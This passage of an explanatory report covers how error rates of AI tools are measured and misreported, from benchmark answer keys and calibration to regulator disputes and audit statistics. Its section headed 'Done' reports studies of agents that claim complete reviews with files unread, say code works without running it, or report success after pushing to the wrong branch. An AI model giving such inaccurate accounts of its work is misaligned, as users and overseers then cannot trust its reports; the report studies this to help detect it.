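| Defects that reviewers catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects expected to remain, at a 90% catch rate | 1 | 4 |
| Defects that actually remain | 4 | 1 |

The system with the higher benchmark score mostly errs by leaving out precedents, which is hard to notice, while the other mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. The higher-scoring system therefore produces worse finished work. A firm that knew only the benchmark scores and the average catch rate would choose the wrong system.

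### Testing the work itself

The firm could test finished memos instead of using the benchmark. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, it samples 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. Before the tool writes anything, two lawyers list the authorities each memo needs, so that they don't base the right answer on what the tool found. The firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review.

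| | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Accept |
| Notice periods | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Reject |

For termination clauses, the firm can be 95% confident that the true defect rate is below 2.35%. For notice periods, it can be equally confident that the rate is above 5.9%, and two finished memos also contained citations that did not lead to a source. Pooling the results would give a defect rate of 4.75%, which is wrong for both kinds of request. The firm would need to test again if it used a new model or an updated database.

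This test requires hundreds of old files and many hours of lawyers' time, which may be too much for a small practice. The firm could reduce the work by authorising the tool for only one kind of request, or by using it to suggest searches instead of drafting.

The total score a developer reports can also hide changes that matter to a particular firm. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, scores on individual questions changed by a median of 6.8 points, but the median change in the total score was 0.7 points because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. A firm whose requests resemble the questions on which scores fell would see a decline that the total doesn't show.

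### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it is. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. They found errors in the answer keys, questions that left out a necessary assumption, and graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key said √6P/18, which is the same number. Ansari and colleagues then repaired or removed the flawed questions and scored the models again. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

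| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, the physicists blamed the model for 4 of the 152 failures they examined. PRISM-Physics had a reported error rate of 87% and a corrected rate of about 5%, a reporting gap of roughly minus 82 points.

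The corrected scores are less certain than they appear in the table. On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only the questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. They would have missed any faulty answer key that matched a wrong answer from the model. This form of verification bias raises the corrected score. On HLE-Physics, the model had the equivalent of about 96 right answers before the correction and 91 afterwards, so the whole rise in its score comes from removing questions. That is fair if the removed questions were all flawed, but it makes the result depend heavily on the physicists' judgement.

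The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is stronger, because Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model scored 82.6% on 56 of the CritPt questions under their own grading, before any repairs, which suggests that its official score was low mainly because of the official grading.

TheoPhysEval had the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-6 Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, but several of its correct answers were first marked wrong because of errors in the human experts' solutions, which the model found. Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept any convention the agents had used.

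Mistakes like these matter more as models improve. If four of the 50 answer keys had stayed wrong, a model with 49 right answers would have scored 90%, for a reported error rate of 10% instead of 2%. For a model that gets half the questions right, the same four mistakes would add only about two false errors to the 25 real ones. When a very good model fails a question, the question is therefore worth rechecking.

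### Measuring stated confidence

A benchmark score is an average, but a user usually wants to know whether to trust one answer. A model can help by stating its confidence, provided the figure is *calibrated*, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

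ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 40% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 11 points. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. Its average confidence is 76.5% and 69.5% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 7 points overall. The expected calibration error is larger because underconfidence in one bin doesn't offset overconfidence in the others.

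The expected calibration error also depends on how the tester bins the answers. If the tester combines the bottom two bins, average confidence in the new bin is 58% and 59% of the answers are right. The error falls from 11 points to 8, although the answers and stated confidences haven't changed. A reported calibration error therefore means little without a description of the bins.

A user who checks only the answers below 90% confidence would leave 500 unchecked. She would expect 25 of them to be wrong, but 100 are. The stated confidence still helps her choose which answers to check. If a second model with the same accuracy stated 69.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but she would have no basis for choosing. If she checked 500 of its answers at random, about 152 errors would remain among the others. The first model leaves her with fewer errors despite its worse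 calibration, because its confidence is higher when it is right.

Once she has seen enough results, she can also correct the first model's stated confidence by reading "95%" as 80%. The correction will work only while her questions stay similar, and she has to redo it for each new version of the model.

### Confidence in practice

Expected calibration error is always at least as large as average overconfidence, whatever bins a tester chooses. For gpt-oss-120b, the model in *The Confidence Game*, this error was therefore at least 10 points on plain mathematics questions and at least 19 in the game. These figures come from one model and one subject, so they are a poor guide to how well calibrated newer models would be on legal or medical questions.

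Faulty answer keys also distort measurements of calibration. If GPT-5.6 Sol had stated 80% confidence on every HLE-Physics question, it would have appeared overconfident by 33 percentage points under the original scoring, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have been only about 1 point under the corrected scoring. Some of the overconfidence measured on very hard tests may therefore come from errors in the answer key.

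Most chatbot users never see a percentage for how likely an answer is to be right, so they judge this from the explanation they read. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions with the model's *internal* confidence, the probability it gave to its answer.

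People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Their judgements also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

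A belief gap can therefore exist even if the model's own estimate is perfect. Suppose a model puts the chance that it is right at 60%, and is right 60% of the time. If its explanation doesn't convey that estimate and leaves a reader 80% sure, the belief gap is 20 points. Better wording is an easy remedy, at least for questions with short answers. No single probability covers a long report with many claims, so it is much less clear what the wording there should reflect.

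### "Done"

An agent that reports "all tasks complete" gives no percentage, and the user may not have watched it work. Three studies from 2026 compare such reports with records of what the agents did.

Tara Research's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models as agents that had to review a set of files. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models.

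This means that out of 1,000 runs, about 321 were complete, 133 were incomplete with the gap disclosed in the report, and 546 were incomplete with a misleading report. If the agents that read everything also reported no gap, a user who read a report with no disclosed gap had only a 37% chance that the agent had opened every file. That chance would probably be higher on a job with fewer files, and it varies too much between models for the 37% figure to be applied to any one of them.

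The researchers had planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Agents covered more of the files when they were required to hand parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents working under them. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report was usually misleading.

Coding agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of completion. For *AgentSWE* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to build and improve other agents, then compared the final reports with the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true share of false admissions could be as high as about 13%.

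In four of the nine unsupported reports, the builder said that its code worked, but the final version had never been run. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its finished program produced the required output on two test cases, but it had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the file it delivered. The agents that these builders edited also made false claims in use. In 13 of 33 runs, at least one of the agent's claims about what it had done conflicted with the logs or the files.

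A coding agent can do the work, pass its tests and still give a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had sent the work to the wrong branch, so the change request it was supposed to update still had the old code. Another agent had to make sure that database tables had the same indexes whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Its tests passed, but its code stopped early for some tables and never checked their indexes.

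Overstatements of success like these made up 69.3% (235) of the unfaithful claims in that study. This percentage covers only unfaithful claims, so it doesn't show how often agents overstate success. In 56 of the claims, an agent treated a limited check as proof of something larger. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated client, which showed that the plugin could start but not that it worked with the real client.

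An agent's choice of which files to open is a hidden action only if nobody looks at the log. A short program can compare the files the agent opened with those on the user's list, which would reveal the unread files in the Tara Research tests. Logs help less with the other cases, because an entry may record that an action finished without showing that it had the intended effect. The user also has to inspect the result.

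Some mistakes would pass both checks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as careful, respectful of a task's limits and open in its communication. When Hong and colleagues asked it to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set the models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra reported these failures accurately but presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch the error, a reader would have needed to know how the experiment should work.

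## Accuracy claims contested by regulators and auditors

A regulator can demand the evidence behind a vendor's error rate, which a customer can only request. The three disputes below made some of that evidence public. Regulators and auditors tend to pick cases that already look bad, so we can't infer from these disputes how common misleading figures are. Two of them ended in settlements, so no court has ruled on whether the figures were false.

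### A text detector advertised as 98% accurate

Workado, an Arizona company, sold software that predicted whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of claiming an accuracy it couldn't support. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised an accuracy of 98% or 98.3%. Its customers were mainly marketers, advertisers, students and other writers, some of whom wanted to find and rewrite sentences that sounded machine-made.

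Workado used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online. The company had not tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, although Workado advertised training on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The 98.3% accuracy figure came from the students' own test on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of writing, where their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts was 74.5%.

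The advertised error rate was therefore 1.7%, while the best available evidence for ordinary text pointed to at least 25.5%, a reporting gap of about 24 points. The 98.3% accuracy figure may well have been right for research abstracts. The lower accuracy figure was public, but customers could have found it only if they knew which model Workado used.

In the FTC's complaint, 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. The FTC's settlement announcement gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text and compared it to a coin toss. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% come from the same test, and half the texts in that test were AI-written, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would get only half of them right.

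The detector was better than a coin toss but much less accurate than advertised. If an editor used it on 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, it would catch 53 of those, miss 47, and wrongly flag 38 articles by human writers. About four in ten of the writers she confronted would be innocent. If the detector had been right 98.3% of the time on both kinds of text, she would have had 98 correct flags and 15 false ones.

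Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, forbids the company to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep its test data and its reasons for thinking that the data suit the product's expected uses, a requirement that directly addresses the mismatch between abstracts and marketing copy. The order imposes no fine, but a later violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

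Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, saying the order already required Workado to have evidence for its claims. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of that evidence on Workado's website within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions a provision with a matching title but doesn't contain that provision. The order therefore lets the FTC ask to see Workado's tests but gives customers no right to see them.

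Workado also had to email its subscribers that the FTC had found no proof for the 98% claim. The required wording didn't include the 74.5% or 53.2% figures, so subscribers who had believed the advertisement didn't get a better figure to use instead.

### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Healthcare Dive reports that it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same rate written as a percentage. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024 and said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

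The attorney general concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. In his announcement, he gave no corrected rate and didn't explain how he reached that conclusion. The public record therefore has no second measurement to compare with the company's figures, so we can't calculate a reporting gap as we can for Workado.

Pieces described its method to Healthcare Dive. It selects summaries at random, and a second AI checks them against the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects the errors. This saves a great deal of reading, since supporting a rate this low takes hundreds of thousands of checked cases. But if the physician reads only the flagged summaries, the count omits any error the second AI misses.

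Suppose the company checks 300,000 summaries, and 12 of them contain a severe hallucination. The second AI flags two of the 12, and a physician confirms both. The company would then report a rate of 0.67 per 100,000, which is below 1, when the true rate was 4. This could happen even if everyone involved were honest and careful. To discover the undercount, the company would also need physicians to review a random sample of the unflagged summaries. These numbers are invented, and the second AI may catch nearly every severe hallucination, but a hospital can't determine whether it does from the reported rate alone.

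The rate also depends on definitions. The attorney general's announcement quotes "<1 per 100,000" without a unit. If the unit were a sentence, and each summary had 20 sentences, the rate would be less than one severe error per 5,000 summaries. A hospital would also need to know what makes a hallucination severe, and whether an error counts if a physician corrects it before anyone acts on it.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company objects that the agreement does not address the safety of its products and includes no financial penalty. It adds that there was no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. This is a fair defence of inventing its own measure, but it makes a clear definition more important, because a hospital can't look up a standard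 one.

The two sides signed an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, in which a company promises to follow certain rules without a trial. If Pieces advertises a measure of accuracy, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor measure the product and keep its advertising consistent with the findings. It must also tell customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask to end it after one.

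A published definition of the error rate would let a hospital judge whether the rate covers the errors it cares about, even if it couldn't check the count of errors. An auditor could check the count, but only repeating the company's calculation on the company's own data would add little.

### An audited figure that relies on complaints

This limit on audits matters in the long dispute over ShotSpotter, a system of outdoor microphones that alerts police to gunfire. Software filters the sounds and locates their source. An employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to send an alert. Any error rate therefore describes the software and the reviewers together. More than 170 police departments use the system, and New York's police department had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023.

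SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5% for ShotSpotter. It hired the consultancy Edgeworth Economics to check these claims, and the resulting *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) put accuracy at 97.63% for 2022. The police departments that received that year's alerts reported 0.36% of them as false.

Edgeworth took its information on errors from SoundThinking's records. When a police department reports a possible mistake, SoundThinking investigates and decides whether one occurred. An alert that nobody reports counts as correct. Suppose a city receives 1,000 alerts, of which 300 are false. Officers find an obvious innocent cause, such as fireworks, for 50 of the 300, and the department reports five of those to SoundThinking. If the company confirms all five as mistakes, the recorded false positive rate is 0.5%, while the true rate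 is 30%.

Unreported shootings make ShotSpotter attractive to police, but they also make its misses hard to count. Edgeworth cites an estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported to police. If ShotSpotter detected 70 of 100 incidents, and police heard about only 12% of the other 30, the records would show about four misses. The system would appear to detect 95% of gunfire instead of 70%.

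Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), an earlier edition, acknowledges that a department that rarely reports mistakes could make the system look too accurate. To test for this, the auditors removed the tenth of departments that reported least, and the 2021 figure fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%. That is good evidence that the high score isn't due to a few departments that under-report. The test doesn't help with mistakes that no department can recognise, because departments can report only the errors they notice.

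SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) rejects criticism that the audit is unreliable and that the company has never published validation tests. But on its website, the company answers the question *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system for false alerts?* with the 0.5% figure from Edgeworth. That figure is based on a count of accepted complaints, which is weaker evidence than a test in which someone knows the cause of every sound.

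### A 90% contract score and a 13% confirmation rate

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered and locate it to within 25 metres. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, from June 2024, gives the formula for the score:

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds).

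The formula in SoundThinking's contract with the city counted every alert as a success, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised its score to 90%. If SoundThinking fell short for at least two months in a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks' fees for that borough. The formula therefore gave the company a reason to avoid misses but not false alarms.

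The comptroller's auditors looked instead at what police found when they responded. Of the 940 alerts officers investigated in June 2023, they confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%). For the remaining 771 (82%), they couldn't establish whether anyone had fired a gun. In the eight months the auditors examined, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. The auditors chose these months themselves and warn that the results can't be projected to other periods.

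| Source of the figure | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth, all customers, 2022 | An alert that a police department says was false | 0.36% of alerts |
| New York contract, January to June 2023 | A known shooting that led to no alert | Below 10% in every borough |
| New York police, June 2023 | An alert that officers judged unfounded | 5% of alerts |
| New York police, June 2023 | An alert that officers didn't confirm | 87% of alerts |

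If officers were right about the alerts they classed as confirmed or unfounded, the true share of false alarms that month was between 5% and 87%. Even 5% is ten times the rate SoundThinking advertises. The difference may arise because New York has more misleading noise than other cities, or because its police don't report every unfounded alert to the company.

SoundThinking (2024) told the comptroller that the audit was "gravely flawed". It argued that officers often find no evidence of a shooting because revolvers keep their shell casings, gunmen may fire from inside cars, and witnesses may refuse to talk. It also sent recordings of alerts that police hadn't confirmed and said even an untrained listener could hear gunfire in them. The police department agreed that confirmed shootings were a poor measure of the system, partly because it doesn't track shootings that detectives confirm later.

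This is a good objection to treating all 87% as errors. The recordings support it, although the company chose them, so they can't show what share of unconfirmed alerts were real. But the same argument weakens the company's figure. If officers often can't find evidence that someone fired a gun, they will also often be unable to show that nobody did, so they will have no mistake to report. SoundThinking's measure counts these uncertain cases as correct instead of unconfirmed, as the comptroller's does.

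The comptroller's office, which could only make recommendations, urged the police not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation and to publish the share of alerts that led to confirmed shootings. The department rejected the first recommendation, arguing that losing the system could endanger the public, and made no commitment on the second. The auditors did find that officers reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after an emergency call about outdoor gunfire. A city might reasonably accept many false alarms in exchange for a faster response, but it would need to know roughly how many there are to make that decision.

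A 2021 study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, found a similar rate in Chicago, where 89% of ShotSpotter alerts led police to no gun-related crime, according to a University of Michigan brief (2026). This figure has the same weakness as New York's 87%, because police may find no crime even when the gunfire was real.

Cities are still buying gunshot detection technology while its error rate remains in dispute. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its ShotSpotter contract in June 2026 (Kinchen, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*, 2026). Phoenix has renewed a $6 million contract, although Buchanan notes that there is limited data to show that such technology is effective (*Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026).

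Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago and is now revising its plan to test gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. If the trial relied only on what officers found at the scene, most alerts could again go unconfirmed. The city could learn more by also asking independent experts to judge a random sample of recordings, including sounds the vendor had dismissed, without telling them the vendor's decisions.

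## How to estimate a tool's error rate after deployment

An organisation that keeps records of its cases can estimate its tool's error rate without a regulator's help. It can follow five steps:

1. Define an error, including what to count, how serious a mistake must be, and how soon the outcome must occur.
2. Draw a random sample of the cases the tool has handled, including cases it did not flag.
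3. Have a grader find the right answer to each case without seeing the tool's answer.
4. Calculate the error rate and a confidence interval.
5. Repeat the audit after each update, and after any change to the tool's threshold or the kinds of cases it handles.

The definition of an error comes first because an organisation that has already seen the results may pick the most flattering definition. The answer key also needs checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) scored AI tools on financial documents using a key that at first had a wrong answer for one case. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because its answer matched the error in the key. All of his automated checks passed, and he found the error only because a result looked implausible.

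Graders who see the tool's answer may accept it without checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking data that an AI had extracted from emissions tables showed a weak tendency to under-report its errors, which saved them work. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by their speakers' attributes, annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own. The comparison was still useful, because the model caught some examples that people had overlooked. But an organisation should recheck some of the agreements as well as the disagreements, because rechecking only the disagreements corrects the grader's mistakes that count against the tool and leaves those that favour it.

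### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose a hospital checks *n* random cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

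| Checks with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Supporting Pieces Technologies' claim of less than one severe hallucination per 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 checks that find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

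Even a good tool, with a true error rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of showing no errors in 300 checks. One error in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. The hospital has to accept those results instead of drawing a new sample each time it finds an error, because even a tool with a true error rate of 1% has about an even chance of producing at least one error-free sample of 300 in 14 attempts.

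The rule also assumes that the checks are independent and that the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, 300 clean checks support a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. A lack of independence can raise the bound much more. Lijo found no errors in 140 AI-written financial briefs, which gives a bound of 2.1%, well below the 4.5% at which a full check would pay for itself in his experiment. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, and he acknowledges that counting them as independent is generous. If briefs from the same set tended to be all right or all wrong, he would in effect have only 20 checks, and the bound would be 14%.

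### Errors among the cases the tool cleared

The tool described earlier raised 585 alarms in 10,000 cases, 90 of them correct, and wrongly cleared 10 of the other 9,415. A clinic that checks only the alarms will learn that most are false but won't find any of the 10 misses.

If it checks 300 alarms and 300 all-clears, it will probably find about 46 correct alarms and no missed cases. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the all-clears could still be wrong, which would be 94 missed cases. The audit therefore gives a good estimate of how many alarms are false, but the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 49% to 100%.

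The clinic can narrow this range by checking more of the cases where a miss is likely. Suppose eight of the ten missed cases are among the 1,000 all-clears whose scores were closest to triggering an alarm. Checking 300 of these would find 2.4 misses on average, compared with 0.3 for 300 random all-clears. Each miss found counts as about 3.3 in the estimate, because the clinic checked three-tenths of the group. The clinic still has to sample the other 8,415 all-clears, since the tool may also give very low scores to some cases it misses. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) develops this approach for tools with very low error rates, and proves that it needs fewer checks than standard sampling methods for the same precision.

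### When the grader makes mistakes

Many organisations use a language model as the grader because it can read thousands of answers cheaply. The share of answers it marks as wrong is a biased estimate of the error rate, but the organisation can correct the bias if it knows how often the grader is mistaken. Here the grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. Then

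true error rate = (share marked wrong + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader marks 12% of answers as wrong, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated error rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong, and the grader marks 75 of them as wrong. It also marks 45 of the 907 right answers as wrong, for a total of 120, or 12%.

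This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. When most answers are right, the formula is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the grader had passed 95 of 100 answers that people had confirmed were right, its true specificity could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. The estimated error rate would then range from about 1% to 13%.

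With even fewer labels, the formula can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether AI systems recommended items that were not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers estimated the grader's specificity from only three confirmed examples of films not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The grader was also wrong on 2% of films but 22% of Amazon products, so its accuracy on films was a poor guide to its accuracy on products.

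### Is the grader worth using?

Measuring the grader's accuracy takes human labels, which the organisation could instead use to estimate the tool's error rate directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out which approach is more precise. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than direct human grading. A small OpenAI model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

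A third method, *prediction-powered inference*, combines the two. People grade a random sample, the language model grades everything, and the organisation adjusts the human result:

error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the grader tracks the human grades, and in the example it is about 0.6. Suppose people find errors in 11% of 200 answers, and the grader marks 14% of those 200 as wrong but only 12% of all answers. The sample seems to contain slightly too many bad answers, so the estimate falls to 11% − 0.6 × 2%, or 9.8%. If the true error rate is 9.3%, the three methods have the following precision:

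| How the organisation uses 200 human grades | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | ±4.0 points |
| To correct the grader with the Rogan–Gladen formula | ±4.5 points |
| Combined with the grader's results | ±3.0 points |

The table assumes that the grader has marked a very large number of answers. Combining the two is best here, but Lee and colleagues show that the result is biased if the tool's accuracy differs between the human-graded sample and the answers the organisation wants to assess. The organisation can avoid this by drawing the sample at random from those answers.

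Lee and colleagues also show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the tool's accuracy changes, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An organisation could then calibrate a grader once and reuse it after every update. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can reverse a comparison between two models when this condition fails. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. A correction that assumed the grader was equally reliable on both models' answers put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader had been barely better than chance at judging Gemma 3's answers. The combined method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 15 points, about three times its true lead.

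An organisation should recalibrate the grader whenever the tool changes. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity with every corrected result, and making weaker claims when their sum is close to 1, since the grader is then little better than guessing.

### Success rates that include the reviewer's work

An organisation's records often show only the final result, after someone has corrected the tool's answers. Suppose a tool gets 850 of 1,000 answers right, and reviewers fix 120 of the 150 errors. The records will show a success rate of 97%, although the tool's own rate is 85%. If a manager removes the reviewers because of this figure, the success rate will fall to 85%, and the number of errors will rise from 30 to 150.

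Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem *masking* and distinguishes the *raw* success rate from the *corrected* one:

corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × share of errors fixed.

The corrected rate alone reveals little about the tool, because very different tools can produce the same one:

| Tool's raw success rate | Errors that reviewers fix | Success rate in the records |
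|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 60% | 97% |
| 85% | 80% | 97% |
| 70% | 90% | 97% |

Here the reviewers create the information gap by correcting the tool's errors, even though nobody is trying to hide anything. Their corrections can also conceal a decline in the tool's performance. If its raw success rate fell from 85% to 75% and reviewers still fixed 80% of its errors, the recorded success rate would fall only two points, from 97% to 95%.

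The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to save the tool's original answers before anyone edits them, then grade both the original and edited versions of a random sample. Counting reviewers' corrections is less informative because it omits the errors they missed. Azevedo also suggests running the tool in a "shadow" channel, where nobody acts on its answers.

In one researcher's reconstruction of a software company's workflow, one stage had a raw success rate of 62% and a rate of 90% after correction. His evidence comes from this reconstruction and simulations based on his own model, so it doesn't show how often corrections hide errors in real companies. But wherever reviewers fix errors before anyone records the result, the recorded error rate will be lower than the tool's actual rate.

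### Agreement between AI reviewers

An organisation could also ask several AI reviewers to grade each answer and treat their agreement as proof that they are right. Suppose it uses three reviewers, each of which is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. What their agreement means depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73% of cases | 100% of cases |
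| They are wrong when they all agree | 0.1% | 10% |

Verdicts are much less reliable when the reviewers always agree. AI reviewers built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that when reviewers rely on the same flawed picture of the cases, no analysis of their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a shared mistake, however many reviewers there are.

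The main example is an imaginary conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts read only those 200 and accept 120. The experts' decisions show that 60% of the nominations were good, but not how many good papers the AI reviewers missed, because no expert read the other 800. The AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper or, if all 800 of the others were acceptable, only 13% of them (120 out of 920).

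The conference can estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed by checking which reviewers found each accepted paper. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second's 36 papers, or one in six. If it also found one in six of all the acceptable papers that the third did not nominate, there would be 216 of them, six times the 36 it found. The first two reviewers together found 66 of these, so they would have missed 150. The three reviewers would then have found at most 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%.

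This bound assumes that a second reviewer is at least as likely to find a paper the first reviewer found as one the first reviewer missed. That assumption could fail if the reviewers are specialists who each look for a different kind of paper, because they could have very few finds in common even when together they miss little.

The conference can avoid this assumption by having experts read a random sample of the rejected papers. Chang and Zhang calculate that a sample of 192 is enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the estimate were 200, the reviewers would have found between 32% and 44% of the acceptable papers. The conference could instead spend the same money on having experts read a fourth AI reviewer's nominations, but if that reviewer resembled the other three, it would add at most 30 acceptable papers, and the conference still wouldn't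 know how many were missing.

### Noticing when the error rate changes

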